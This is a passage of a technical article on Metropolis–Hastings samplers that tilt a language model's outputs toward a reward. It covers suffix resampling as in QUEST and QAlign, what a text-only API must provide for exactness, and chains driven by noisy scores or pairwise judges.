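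To go from Ab to Bb, the chain has to cut at position 1 (probability 0.5) and generate Bb (0.05). The reward rises, so the sampler always accepts, and the probability of the move is 0.025 per step. To go back, it has to cut at position 1 (0.5), generate Ab (0.45) and accept a drop of 2β (0.135). The product is about 0.030. The moves have different probabilities, but the chain is also at the two responses for different shares of the time:

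Ab to Bb: 0.448 · 0.025 = 0.0112

Bb to Ab: 0.368 · 0.0305 = 0.0112

The same calculation for every pair gives the complete table of step probabilities. Rows are the current response and columns are the next one.

| From | to Aa | to Ab | to Ba | to Bb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aa | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Ab | 0.175 | 0.791 | 0.009 | 0.025 |
| Ba | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| Bb | 0.011 | 0.030 | 0.014 | 0.945 |

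The move from Aa to Ab can happen through either cut point, with probability 0.225 through the first and 0.25 through the second, for a total of 0.475. The flow from Aa to Ab is 0.165 · 0.475 ≈ 0.078, and the flow back is 0.448 · 0.175 ≈ 0.078.

### From editing tokens to resampling suffixes

Earlier Metropolis–Hastings samplers for text mostly changed one token at a time. Miao and colleagues used such edits in 2018 to generate sentences under constraints. *Mix and Match* (Mireshghallah, Goyal and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2022) combines several scores, such as fluency and positive sentiment, into a single target. At each step, its sampler hides a random token, and BERT, a network trained to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides, proposes a replacement. The acceptance probability depends on the change in the combined score and on the probabilities that BERT assigns to the old and new tokens.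 The scoring models can therefore be black boxes, but the proposal model must provide its token probabilities. The edits never change the number of tokens. A chain makes 8 to 15 passes over the sentence, so a sentence with 20 editable tokens takes 160 to 300 steps.

Gibbs sampling resamples each token in turn without any rejections. It works with BERT only if the probabilities for the separate positions all come from one consistent distribution over sentences. Faria and Smith report that Goyal and colleagues found that BERT-like models do not satisfy this condition, and added the acceptance step to correct for it.

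Faria and colleagues also objected that a chain of single-token edits can get stuck where every neighbouring sentence is bad, and that changing one word at a time seldom produces plausible text. The version of token editing they discuss draws the new token with probability proportional to the target, which requires scoring the whole sentence once for every candidate token. QUEST, their sampler for machine translation, instead generates one new suffix and scores the result once. They compared the two proposals on a single example, drawing 25,000 candidates from each. Token edits almost always lowered the reward, while about half of the new suffixes raised it. One example is weak evidence, but the gap is large enough that it is hard to attribute to that example alone.

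Dorman and colleagues identify QUEST and its successor as forms of transition path sampling, which physicists and chemists had already developed to study rare events in simulated systems. That method cuts a simulated trajectory at a random time, runs the simulation forward again from there, and accepts or rejects the result. A language model's response is also a trajectory, with tokens in place of time steps. Dorman and colleagues use the method to find unusual outputs of a small model trained on children's stories, including stories that are very hard to read. Their tilt uses a readability index in place of a reward.

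QUEST had the right proposal, but its main target, proportional to exp(r/β) alone, contains no model probabilities to offset those in the proposal. The acceptance ratio therefore keeps the factor p(u|x,s)/p(v|x,s), which takes log-probabilities to compute. The general pattern is easy to work out. For a target proportional to p(y|x)ᵏ · exp(r/β), suffix resampling from the base model leaves the factor

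[ p(v|x,s) / p(u|x,s) ]ᵏ⁻¹

which disappears for all responses only when k is 1. In the example, a move from Ab to Bb through cut point 1 leaves a factor of 9 when k is 0, as in QUEST's main target, and 1/9 when k is 2.

Power sampling raises the model's probabilities to a power k above 1 to favour responses that are already likely under the model. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) applies Metropolis–Hastings with resampled suffixes to such a target. *PreSTO* (2026), which speeds up power sampling, still adds up the log-probabilities of the old and new suffixes at every step, so its serving software has to return them. Resampling suffixes therefore removes the need for probabilities only if the target contains the proposal model's probability to the first power.

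Faria and colleagues derived the probability-free rule in the QUEST paper, as a variant that targets the tilted distribution, and noted that it needs neither weights nor log-probabilities. The variant appears only in a brief comparison in an appendix. In 2025, Faria and Smith made it their main method under the name QAlign. They replaced the translation metric with a reward model and used the chain's states to choose one final answer, by voting or by minimum Bayes risk selection, whereas QUEST was meant to produce a varied set of translations. They also warn that the probability-free rule no longer applies when the proposal comes from a model other than the base model.

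### Rejected steps count as repeats

When Metropolis–Hastings rejects a proposal, it records the current response again, whereas rejection sampling discards rejected draws. Leaving out these repeats changes the distribution, because a response with a high tilted probability gets much of its share from long stays. In the example, the chain stays at Bb for about 18 steps per visit, compared with about 5 at Ab and fewer than 2 at Aa or Ba. The chain rarely visits Bb, so without the long stays Bb would be badly underrepresented.

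The pseudocode for QUEST appears to make this mistake. Algorithm 1 advances the index of the stored list only when the sampler accepts a candidate, so a rejected step adds no entry. The published conference version by Faria and colleagues has the same pseudocode.

Such a list converges to a distribution proportional to π(y|x) · a(y), where a(y) is the overall probability that the sampler accepts a candidate proposed from y. Once the chain has reached π, the probability that a given step adds y′ to the list is the total accepted flow into y′. By detailed balance, this equals the total accepted flow out of y′, which is π(y′|x) · a(y′). The factor a(y) tends to be small for high-reward responses because most candidates are worse, so the list has a weaker tilt than the user asked for.

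In the example, a(y) is 1 for Aa and Ba, 0.68 for Ab and 0.33 for Bb. These figures include candidates identical to the current response, which the sampler always accepts. Removing these candidates as well distorts the list further.

| What the list contains | Aa | Ab | Ba | Bb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The current response after every step | 16% | 45% | 2% | 37% |
| Accepted candidates only | 27% | 50% | 3% | 20% |
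| Accepted candidates that differ from the current response | 40% | 44% | 6% | 10% |

It is unclear whether this affected the published results. The main text of the QUEST paper correctly says that the chain stays at its current response after a rejection, and the pseudocode may just be a careless summary. The page for the software package that Faria and colleagues released shows how to run a chain and print its samples, but not whether they include repeats. The description of QAlign is similarly inconsistent. Faria and Smith write that a rejected step repeats the current response, but also that the method returns "the set of accepted samples". Their formula for choosing the final answer correctly averages over all T + 1 states. The algorithm that Dorman and colleagues print stores the current state after every step.

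To save memory, a sampler can store each response once, along with the number of steps the chain stayed on it, and use that number as the response's weight.

### Starting state and convergence

Detailed balance ensures that a chain that has reached π stays there. To reach π from another starting point, the chain must also be irreducible and aperiodic. An irreducible chain can get from any response to any other with positive tilted probability in a finite number of steps. An aperiodic chain is not limited to returning to its states at fixed intervals, as it would be if it alternated forever between two groups of responses.

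Suffix resampling meets the first condition because it can cut at position 1 and regenerate the whole response. Any response with positive probability under π also has positive probability under the base model, so the chain can reach it in a single step if rewards are finite. Suffix resampling meets the second condition because the base model can always regenerate the suffix that was just cut, which leaves the chain where it was.

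A small change in how cut points are numbered can make the chain lose irreducibility. In the derivation by Dorman and colleagues, the cut point is the last token that the sampler keeps, and it is at least 1, so the first token never changes, as they note. In the running example, a chain that starts with A would never reach a response that begins with B. It would settle at 27% Aa and 73% Ab, and nothing in its output would look wrong. Starting many chains from independent base-model responses would not help, because 90% of them would begin with A and keep it. Allowing the sampler to keep zero tokens fixes the problem.

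The starting response does not matter in the long run, as long as its tilted probability is positive. QUEST and QAlign start with an ordinary response from the base model. If the target excludes some responses, an ordinary response may be one of them and so an invalid starting point. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), which samples text that must obey a formal grammar, starts from the output of a decoder that enforces it.

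The start does matter in the short run, because the distribution of the first states is closer to the base model's than to the target. If the chain in the example starts from a base-model response, its probability of being at Bb changes as follows.

| Steps taken | 0 | 10 | 20 | 50 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of Bb | 5% | 24% | 31% | 36% | 37% |

The usual precaution is to discard the first part of the chain, called the burn-in. QUEST has a setting for the length of the burn-in. QAlign's averaging formula includes every state, starting with the first response, so the influence of the start fades only as the chain gets longer. The burn-in a chain needs depends on its mixing time, which the convergence theorem does not specify. The states after the burn-in are not independent, since neighbouring ones usually share a prefix and are often identical. The error of an average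 over T states still shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, but with a larger constant than for independent samples from π.

Dorman and colleagues use annealing to reach a strong tilt faster. They begin with a weak tilt, run the chain for a fixed number of steps, strengthen the tilt a little, and continue from the last response. Similar tilts have similar target distributions, so each stage starts close to its target.

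## What must the interface provide for the method to be exact?

Suffix resampling needs no probabilities because the proposal and the tilted distribution contain the same ones. This depends on what the service does with a prefix. Let g(v|x,s) be the probability that the service returns the suffix v when it receives the prompt x and the prefix s. If u is the old suffix, the correct acceptance ratio is

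exp((r(new) − r(old))/β) · |old|/|new| · [ p(v|x,s) · g(u|x,s) ] / [ p(u|x,s) · g(v|x,s) ]

The last factor is one when g equals p. Otherwise, a user who sees only text cannot compute it, and leaving it out makes the chain converge to a different distribution, with no sign of the error in the output.

### The same model, prompt and settings

A chain that runs entirely at a sampling temperature of 0.8 is exact, but its target is the reward-tilted version of the model's distribution at that temperature. In the two-token example, sampling at 0.8 lowers the share of responses that begin with B from 39% to 27%. If the settings vary from step to step, the chain generally has no explicit target distribution. Only the starting response may come from another source, because its influence fades as the chain runs.

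Truncation also changes the base model, though less obviously. Top-k sampling keeps the k likeliest next tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities separately at each position. If the surviving tokens held 90% of the probability after one prefix and 50% after another, rescaling favours continuations of the second prefix by a factor of 1.8. *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can reverse which of two responses is more likely. Suffix resampling tilts this distorted distribution, since the service draws from it. The distortion may not make the text worse. In most of the settings the paper tested, ordinary truncation produced text more similar to human writing than a version that removes the same responses but rescales only once, over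 complete texts.

The prompt must also stay the same. If it showed the model its last answer and asked for a better one, the acceptance rule would again include token probabilities. Faria and Smith doubt that such requests would help much anyway, since even strong models often fail to find errors in their own reasoning.

A length limit can break the condition. If every request allows 500 new tokens, a fresh response never exceeds 500, but a response that keeps a 300-token prefix can grow to 800. The sampler could never generate an 800-token response from the first cut point. Limiting each request to 500 tokens minus the length of the prefix fixes this.

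Services sometimes control the sampling settings themselves. OpenRouter silently ignores temperature, top-p and top-k for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, so a user who requests other values gets the defaults. Defaults can also change. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) record that the default top-p went from 0.999 to 0.99 for all models on 22 May 2025. Any run that crossed that date without setting top-p therefore mixed samples from two base models.

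Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the reference page for requests to its models, describes an optional setting that passes a declined request to a substitute model. A sampler must leave this setting off. The sampler can instead treat a refusal as a candidate with reward minus infinity, which it always rejects. The chain then samples from π restricted to responses that are not refused, but only if the decision to refuse depends on the complete text alone and not on where the sampler cut it.

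The cancellation also assumes fresh randomness at every step. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), a secret key and the few preceding words now determine choices that would otherwise be made with an ordinary random number. If the same key and words always led to the same choice, repeated continuations of one prefix would not be independent. Anthropic does not say whether this happens. A user can check by sending one prefix many times and seeing whether continuations repeat more often than expected by chance.

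### Continuing or answering afresh

Some services accept a partial response only as part of the user's message. For models that no longer continue a prefix, Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* suggests quoting the partial text in a new message and asking the model to continue from there. This works for finishing an interrupted essay, but it changes the prompt, so the continuation follows a different distribution.

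Suppose that in the two-token example a model continuing in this way chooses b 80% of the time instead of 50%, while fresh responses are unchanged. A chain that uses the usual acceptance rule then settles at 10% Aa, 49% Ab, 1% Ba and 40% Bb, instead of the correct 16%, 45%, 2% and 37%. The error is modest here because half the steps regenerate the whole response. It would be larger for long responses, where nearly every step keeps some text.

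For short prefixes, the user can test directly whether g equals p. The user draws many complete responses, keeps those that begin with a chosen phrase, and compares what follows with the service's continuations of that phrase. If the two differ by more than sampling error, g is not p, whatever the cause.

### Cutting text between tokens

The derivation cuts a response between two tokens. A text interface returns a string, and when the user sends part of it back, the service splits it into tokens again. The new tokens may differ from the ones the model generated.

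Suppose a model begins its response with the single token "cattle" 60% of the time and with "cat" 40% of the time. After the token "cat", it writes "tle" only 1% of the time, because "cattle" has its own token. About 60% of responses that begin with the letters c-a-t therefore continue with "tle". But if the user cuts a response after those three letters and sends them back, the service tokenizes them as "cat", and the model continues with "tle" only 1% of the time.

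Suppose a chain picks either this cut or the start of the response with equal probability. If all rewards are equal, the chain should reproduce the base model's distribution and produce "cattle" about 60% of the time, but it does so only 31% of the time.

The problem disappears if the interface accepts token IDs instead of text, as software for open-weight models often does. If it accepts only text, the usual remedy is to cut the response only at stable boundaries, where tokenising the two parts separately gives the same tokens as tokenising the whole response. Many tokenisers attach a space to the word that follows it, so cutting just before a space is usually safe. Cutting just after one usually changes the tokens, because it separates the next word from the space that belongs to its token.

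This changes the acceptance rule. Let K(y) be the number of eligible cut points in response y, including the start, which is always eligible because no text goes back. If the sampler chooses among them with equal probability, the general form that Faria and colleagues derived for arbitrary cut rules gives

α = min{ 1, exp((r(new) − r(old))/β) · K(old)/K(new) }

If a response has 12 eligible cut points and a candidate has 9, the ratio is 12/9, or about 1.33, regardless of how many tokens each contains. The sampler must also check that the chosen cut is eligible in the candidate, and reject the candidate if it is not. For example, if the sampler cuts "cat sat" after "cat" and the model continues with "tle", the cut falls inside the word "cattle", so the sampler could not have chosen it in the reverse move.

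Even with this correction, the method is exact only if the model always writes a text with the tokens the tokeniser would choose. A model may occasionally produce "cattle" as "cat" and "tle", and the returned text looks the same either way. This error is probably small for ordinary prose, but a user cannot measure it without the tokeniser. Rules for finding stable boundaries also need rechecking when the tokeniser changes. Anthropic introduced a new tokeniser with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026 that produces roughly 30% more tokens for the same text.

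A sampler that has to cut inside a word can go back to the last stable boundary and generate continuations from there until one begins with the letters it must keep. This is rejection sampling on a few characters. It gives the right probabilities for the text, but it takes many attempts if a continuation is unlikely to begin with those letters.

### Which commercial models continue a prefix?

Anthropic calls the feature prefill. According to its reference page as of 29 November 2026, when a request ends with a partial response from the model, the model continues directly from that text. Models without the feature return an error. Anthropic has withdrawn it from its newer models one after another.

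| Claude model | Continues a partly written response? | Date of Anthropic's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 25 November 2026 |
| Opus 4.6 | No | 5 February 2026 |
| Fable 5, Mythos 5 | No | 9 June 2026 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Can return an error | 7 October 2026 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Sonnet 5.5 | No | 25 November 2026 |
| Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | No | 4 December 2026 |

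The last row comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. Sonnet 4.5, one of the two models in the first row, was due to retire from Anthropic's own API on 30 November 2026. Newer models still have one exception, which lets a user send the interrupted text once to an eligible substitute model after certain refusals, and that model continues it. A chain cannot use this exception because a different model writes the continuation and the permission covers only the refused text.

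In 2025, Faria and Smith expected their method to work with closed models. This was reasonable at the time, but Anthropic's newest models no longer allow suffix resampling within a response. Open-weight models still allow it, but anyone who runs one can usually read its token probabilities, so not needing them is less of an advantage there.

### Hidden reasoning

Many recent models write a long stretch of reasoning z, hidden from the user, before the visible answer y. The probability of y is the sum, over every possible z, of the probability of z times the probability of y given z. Resampling the end of y therefore requires deciding which reasoning should precede it.

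One correct procedure keeps the reasoning z and the start of the answer y, and regenerates the rest of the answer. The chain's state is then the pair (z, y), and the model's probabilities cancel as before. The user must be able to send z back but does not need to read it. Anthropic returns z in encrypted form, but for its newer models it requires the conversation to end with a user message, so the user cannot put the start of an answer after the reasoning.

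A model that reasons afresh after seeing the first half of an answer may not reach the thoughts that would have led it to write that half, so new reasoning cannot replace the original. Switching reasoning off avoids this problem but changes the base model. Users must also switch it off to prefill older Claude models, which accept prefill only in requests without extended reasoning, according to Anthropic's September 2025 documentation. On Fable 5.2, users cannot switch reasoning off.

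In long tasks where the model alternates with a user or with tools, the sampler can still cut between turns. It sends back the earlier turns unchanged, with their encrypted reasoning, and regenerates everything after them. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a check that returns an error if anything before a block of reasoning has changed. The check applies to all accounts on Fable 5.2 and, on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. Users can choose to have the service drop the affected reasoning instead, but the model then continues without it and the cancellation fails. The tools must also behave as they would have the first time, so the sampler may have to restore files or databases to their state at the cut.

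### When only complete responses are available

The whole-response chain, which asks for a fresh response at every step, avoids all the problems with prefixes. Its acceptance rule has no length ratio:

α = min{ 1, exp((r(new) − r(old))/β) }

Including the ratio by mistake would favour short responses. Hidden reasoning is not a problem here, because each proposal draws new reasoning and a new answer together. The model, prompt and settings must still stay the same.

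Gareev and colleagues used this kind of chain for their single-rescaling version of truncation, although their target also required token probabilities. They chose independent proposals partly because they could generate them in batches. For each model and setting, they drew 100,000 texts and used them to run 200 chains of 500 proposals each. A user whose target is defined by a reward can likewise collect and score all the responses before running the accept-or-reject steps. How fast such a chain converges depends on the coverage coefficient, as with rejection sampling.

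A suffix step generates about half as many tokens, but this does not always halve the price. The table assumes a prompt of 2,000 tokens and responses of 1,000, at Anthropic's prices for Fable 5.2 of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The suffix row is hypothetical because Fable 5.2 does not continue prefixes. Caching lets the service reuse its work on a repeated prompt, and Anthropic charges $0.20 per million cached tokens. The table leaves out the initial charge for storing the prompt.

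| Cost per step | No caching | Prompt in cache | Batch, no caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 5.6 cents | 4.0 cents | 2.8 cents |
| Suffix, on average | 4.0 cents | 2.4 cents | – |

The last column uses the 50% discount for batch requests that Anthropic listed in December 2024. A single suffix chain gains little from batching because each request depends on the outcome of the previous one. The whole-response chain can send all its requests at once, so with the discount each step costs only slightly more than a suffix step with caching.

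Caching is also less useful on the older models that still continue a prefix. Anthropic caches prompts on Haiku 4.5 only if they have at least 4,096 tokens, so a suffix chain with a 2,000-token prompt would incur the full input price at every step. The whole-response chain costs much more on models with hidden reasoning, because Anthropic bills the reasoning as output. If 5,000 tokens of reasoning precede each 1,000-token answer, the output alone costs 24 cents per step at Fable 5.2's standard price, or 12 cents in a batch.

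## What if the score is noisy or only a comparison?

The acceptance rule assumes that scoring the same response twice gives the same number. Most trained reward models do this, but a language model that rates answers out of ten can return a different rating on each call, and a test suite with random inputs may pass a program once and fail it the next time. Other judges give no number and only pick the better of two responses. A Metropolis–Hastings chain can use either kind of judge, but its target distribution depends on when the sampler calls the judge and how it uses the result.

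### A noisy score that the sampler keeps

Suppose a scorer returns a random number R whose average is the reward r(x,y). The sampler calls the scorer once for each candidate and uses R in the acceptance rule. If the sampler accepts the candidate, it stores R and reuses it until the chain moves to another response.

The state of this chain is the pair (y, R). Let f(R|y) be the probability density of the score R for response y. The base model generates the text of each candidate and the scorer generates its number, so the proposal contains f as well as the model's probabilities. Both cancel if the target is proportional to

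p(y|x) · f(R|y) · exp(R/β)

The chain is therefore exact for this target. Averaging over the possible scores gives the distribution of the text alone, which is proportional to p(y|x) times the average of exp(R/β) for that response. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation s(y), this average is

exp( r(x,y)/β ) · exp( s(y)²/(2β²) )

If the noise is the same for every response, the second factor is a constant and is absorbed into Z, so the chain samples from π however large the noise is. If the noise varies, responses with noisier scores become more likely, as if each response's reward were s(y)²/(2β) higher. This happens because an overestimate raises the exponential by more than an equal underestimate lowers it.

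In the two-token example, suppose only Bb has a noisy score. Noise with a standard deviation of β raises Bb's share from 37% to 49%, and a standard deviation of 2β raises it to 81%. Averaging several scores per candidate reduces this shift. With a standard deviation of 2β, averaging four scores brings the share back to 49%, and averaging 16 brings it to 40%. A user who knows the standard deviation s(y) can remove the shift by subtracting s(y)²/(2β) from each score.

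Random pass/fail verdicts change the target more drastically. If a response passes with probability q(y) and a pass counts as a reward of one, the average of exp(R/β) is 1 + q(y) · (exp(1/β) − 1). This is linear in the pass rate, so a response that passes 90% of the time gets at most twice the weight of one that passes 45% of the time, whatever the value of β. If the pass rate itself were the reward, the factor at β = 0.1 would be 90.

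Keeping the score also slows the chain. If noise makes a response's score 3β too high, the sampler accepts an equally good candidate with an accurate score only 5% of the time. *Barker's algorithm for Bayesian inference with intractable likelihoods* (2017) notes the same drawback in pseudo-marginal methods, which are samplers that keep a random estimate along with the state.

### Scoring again at every step

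Rescoring both responses at every step keeps a lucky score from lasting, but the chain no longer samples from π, even if all scores are equally noisy. As Ceperley and Dewing explain in *The Penalty Method for Random Walks with Uncertain Energies*, the noise does not average out because the acceptance probability is a nonlinear function of the reward difference, curved and capped at one. When they ignored the noise in a simulation of a particle with two preferred positions, the distribution was much smoother than the correct one.

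The same flattening occurs in the two-token example. With noise of standard deviation β on every score, a whole-response chain that rescores at every step gives Bb a probability of 22% instead of 37%. If the chain keeps each score, the probability stays at 37%.

Ceperley and Dewing correct the acceptance rule for the noise. Let D be the measured reward difference divided by β, and let σ² be its variance, which is (s(y)² + s(y′)²)/β² when the two scores have independent errors. The sampler accepts with probability

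α = min{ 1, exp(D − σ²/2) }

They prove that this restores detailed balance for π if the noise is Gaussian with known variance, even if the variance differs between pairs of responses. Under suffix resampling, the length ratio still multiplies the exponential.

The penalty σ²/2 makes the sampler reject more candidates. In a simulation of molecular hydrogen, *The Coupled Electronic-Ionic Monte Carlo Simulation Method* reports an acceptance rate of 52%, compared with 71% if the candidates rejected because of noise had been accepted. The variance is also rarely known, and Ceperley and Dewing warn that it is harder to estimate than the difference itself. *Uncertainty in AI-driven Monte Carlo simulations* (2025) estimates the variance from the disagreement within an ensemble of neural networks. A user could do the same with several reward models, but their disagreement would not reveal an error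 they all share.

Reducing the noise first may take less compute than relying on the penalty alone. In Ceperley and Dewing's example, the best noise level depends on how long it takes to bring σ down to one. Their formula for one group of averages puts the best σ at about 1.4 if this takes as long as the rest of the step, and at about 0.8 if it takes a tenth as long. So averaging a few scores is usually worthwhile when generating a response takes much more compute than scoring it.

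### A comparison as the accept/reject step

With the right kind of noise, rescoring needs no correction. Suppose the sampler scores both responses afresh and moves to whichever scores higher. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution with scale β, a lopsided bell curve, the candidate wins with probability

exp(r′/β) / ( exp(r/β) + exp(r′/β) )

This is a valid acceptance probability for a whole-response chain. It is a case of Barker's rule, which Barker proposed in 1965 for calculations on plasmas, according to *A Survey of Monte Carlo Methods for Parameter Estimation* (2021). If t is the ratio inside the Metropolis–Hastings rule, Barker's rule accepts with probability t/(1 + t) instead of min{1, t}. The reverse move has ratio 1/t, so its acceptance probability is 1/(1 + t). Dividing the forward probability by the reverse one gives t, as detailed balance requires.

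The same formula is the standard model of how people choose between two options. In the Bradley–Terry model, each response has a utility u, and a judge prefers y′ to y with probability

exp(u(y′)) / ( exp(u(y)) + exp(u(y′)) )

One comparison by such a judge can therefore replace the acceptance step. The sampler asks the base model for a fresh response, shows it to the judge alongside the current one, and keeps whichever the judge picks. This requires no scores, and the variability in the judge's choices replaces the random number used to accept or reject a response. The chain samples from a distribution proportional to p(y|x) · exp(u(y)).

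If the utilities in the two-token example are the values of r/β, the judge prefers Bb to Ab 88% of the time. The flow from Ab to Bb is then 0.448 · 0.05 · 0.881, and the flow back is 0.368 · 0.45 · 0.119, both of which are about 0.020.

*Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People* (Sanborn and Griffiths, 2007) introduced this idea to study how people represent categories. Participants chose whether to accept a proposed change to an object, and the resulting chain sampled from each participant's idea of the category. *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2024) replaced the participants with language models and found that adaptive sampling was more efficient than asking the models directly.

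*Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026) applied the method to images. Four commercial and open models compared pairs of images that differed in one adjustable feature and picked the one that better matched a word such as "trustworthy". For each model and word, the experiment ran ten chains of 2,000 comparisons. The proposals were uniform over each feature's range, so the target contained only the judge's utility, without the factor of p(y|x) that appears when a language model generates the proposals.

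The strength of the tilt depends on how random the judge is. Cherep and colleagues point out that the method assumes people choose each option in proportion to their underlying preference for it, rather than always picking the better one. If the judge always picks the better response, the chain becomes a search that keeps the best response found so far. A language model judge sampled at temperature zero behaves this way if its verdicts are consistent.

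Many reward models are trained by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to human choices. With such a reward model, β = 1 gives the same target as a chain in which one typical rater makes each decision, to the extent that the fitted model describes the raters.

Barker's rule accepts fewer candidates than Metropolis–Hastings. For example, it accepts half of those that tie with the current response, while Metropolis–Hastings accepts all of them. *Exact MCMC for Intractable Proposals* (2024) cites a proof that Metropolis–Hastings is at most twice as efficient as Barker's rule. It also reports that Metropolis–Hastings is 1.39 times as efficient for samplers that make small random moves, when the move size is tuned separately for each rule.

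### Stronger tilts and suffix resampling

To strengthen the tilt, the sampler can ask for k independent judgments of the same pair and accept only if all of them favour the candidate. Write P for the chance that one judgment favours the candidate. The sampler accepts with probability Pᵏ, and it would accept the reverse move with probability (1 − P)ᵏ. Under the Bradley–Terry model, P/(1 − P) is exp(u(y′) − u(y)), so

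Pᵏ / (1 − P)ᵏ = exp( k · (u(y′) − u(y)) )

This is the ratio for a target proportional to p(y|x) · exp(k · u(y)), so requiring k unanimous judgments sets β to 1/k in units of the judge's utility.

With a majority vote, the target is no longer an exact tilt. With three votes, a utility advantage of 1 gives log-odds of 1.53 for acceptance, and an advantage of 2 gives 3.20. The second is more than double the first, so no rescaling of the utility reproduces both.

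Requiring unanimity wastes many candidates. If two responses are equally good and k is 3, the sampler accepts the candidate one time in eight, after an average of 1.75 judgments if it stops at the first unfavourable one. It can instead keep requesting judgments until one response has been preferred k more times than the other. The candidate is then accepted with probability Pᵏ/(Pᵏ + (1 − P)ᵏ), which is Barker's rule with β = 1/k. In the same example, this takes nine judgments on average and accepts the candidate half the time. Each accepted move therefore takes an average of two generated responses and 18 judgments, compared with eight responses and 14 judgments under unanimity.

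Suffix resampling also needs the length ratio, which a judge's verdict does not contain. The sampler can apply it with a separate random draw:

1. Generate the candidate and continue with probability min{1, |old|/|new|}. Otherwise reject it.
2. Ask for the k judgments, and accept the candidate if all of them favour it.

If the length rises from 80 to 120 tokens, the first step accepts the move with probability 2/3 and would accept the reverse move with probability 1. The ratio of these probabilities is 80/120, which is the required correction. The random draw comes first because a rejection there makes the judgments unnecessary.

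These variations work because multiplying a valid acceptance probability by a factor that is the same in both directions preserves detailed balance (*Metropolis Sampling*, 2017). The unanimity rule's acceptance probability is the lead-by-k rule's multiplied by Pᵏ + (1 − P)ᵏ, which does not change when the two responses swap places.

### Order bias and correlated votes

The assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model include a single underlying reward and judgments that are independent across pairs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says these assumptions often fail in practice. A judge may also favour whichever response comes first.

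Suppose showing a response first adds 1 to its log-odds of being preferred. If the sampler always shows the candidate second, a true utility advantage of 1 acts like an advantage of 1.43, because the bias makes the chain more likely to stay at its current response and cuts the acceptance probability of weaker candidates by a larger factor. If the sampler always shows the candidate first, the same advantage acts like 0.57.

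Cherep and colleagues randomise the order of the two responses in every comparison. This treats them alike but does not fully restore the Bradley–Terry model. In the same example, the advantage of 1 acts like one of 0.80, and larger advantages shrink by a smaller proportion.

Asking for the comparison once in each order, and accepting the candidate only if both judgments favour it, removes the position bias exactly. If the first position adds b to the log-odds, the two judgments contribute factors of exp(d + b) and exp(d − b) to the acceptance ratio, where d is the utility difference. Their product is exp(2d), so β is 1/2 whatever b is. The bias also cancels for any even k if half the judgments are made in each order. This requires b to be the same for every pair, so a bias that grows with response length, for instance, would not cancel.

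Repeated judgments must also be independent. Three answers from one person who remembers the first are effectively one answer, and so are three copies of a cached reply. If, half of the time, the second and third judgments both copy the first, an advantage of 1 with k = 3 acts like 1.36 instead of 3, so the tilt is much weaker than the user intended. Separate calls to a language model with fresh randomness avoid this problem, as long as no call includes the earlier verdicts. Any bias the calls share becomes part of the preference that the chain samples from.

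### Preferences that go in circles

Judges who are each consistent can together produce preferences that no utility explains. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) gives an example in which three annotators rank three outputs, from worst to best, as 1, 2, 3; 3, 1, 2; and 2, 3, 1. Two annotators prefer 2 to 1, two prefer 3 to 2, and two prefer 1 to 3. The Bradley–Terry model and most of its relatives assume a hidden overall ranking, as *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (Lee and Chen, 2026) notes, but no such ranking exists here.

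Suppose a random annotator judges each step of a comparison chain, and the base model generates the three outputs equally often. The chain still settles at one-third for each output, but it moves from 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1 twice as often as in the opposite direction, so detailed balance fails. With less symmetrical preferences, the chain would still have a stationary distribution, but the tilt formula would not describe it.

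Koriyama and Liang build a different chain that doesn't assume transitivity. Let U(y,y′) be a number that is larger the more people prefer y′ to y, such as the share who prefer y′ minus one half. From y, the chain draws its next response with probability proportional to

p(y′|x) · exp(U(y,y′))

Each step samples from the base model tilted by a reward that depends on the current response. A text-only user could do this by rejection sampling, which takes at most 2.72 draws per step on average when U is between −1/2 and 1/2. But rejection sampling requires the value of U, which a single verdict does not provide.

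The speed of convergence depends on how far preferences are from being transitive. Koriyama and Liang approximate U(y,y′) by a sum g(y) + f(y′) and call the smallest achievable maximum error ‖U‖⊕. They prove that each step multiplies the total variation distance from the stationary distribution by at most

c = min{ 1 − exp(−2‖U‖⊕), ‖U‖⊕ }

If U is exactly such a sum, c is zero and one step gives the ordinary tilted distribution with reward f. In the three-annotator example, ‖U‖⊕ is 1/6, so the distance shrinks at least sixfold per step. The guarantee is weaker when preferences are stronger. If U is 30 times larger, ‖U‖⊕ is 5 and c is 0.99995.

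When ‖U‖⊕ is small, the first step from the base model produces approximately the tilted distribution whose reward is a response's average U against base-model responses. The second step adds most of the correction for intransitivity. Koriyama and Liang therefore suggest that two steps may be enough when each step takes a lot of computation.

Their chain may also help a user looking for one particular output. In the three-annotator example, the first annotator needs three independent draws on average to get their favourite, output 3. A chain that always moves to the output the group most prefers over the current one reaches it in two outputs on average, including the first draw.

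## Why does left-to-right generation slow exploration?

Detailed balance ensures that a chain eventually approaches the tilted distribution, but this can take more steps than anyone could realistically run. Suffix resampling is especially slow because a language model continues text from left to right, so the sampler cannot replace the opening of a response and keep the rest. To change the first word, it must discard everything after it and generate a new response, which may not be good enough to accept.

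### Mixing time, spectral gap and effective sample size

The mixing time is the number of steps after which the chain's distribution is within a chosen total variation distance of π for every starting response. The examples below use a distance of 1%.

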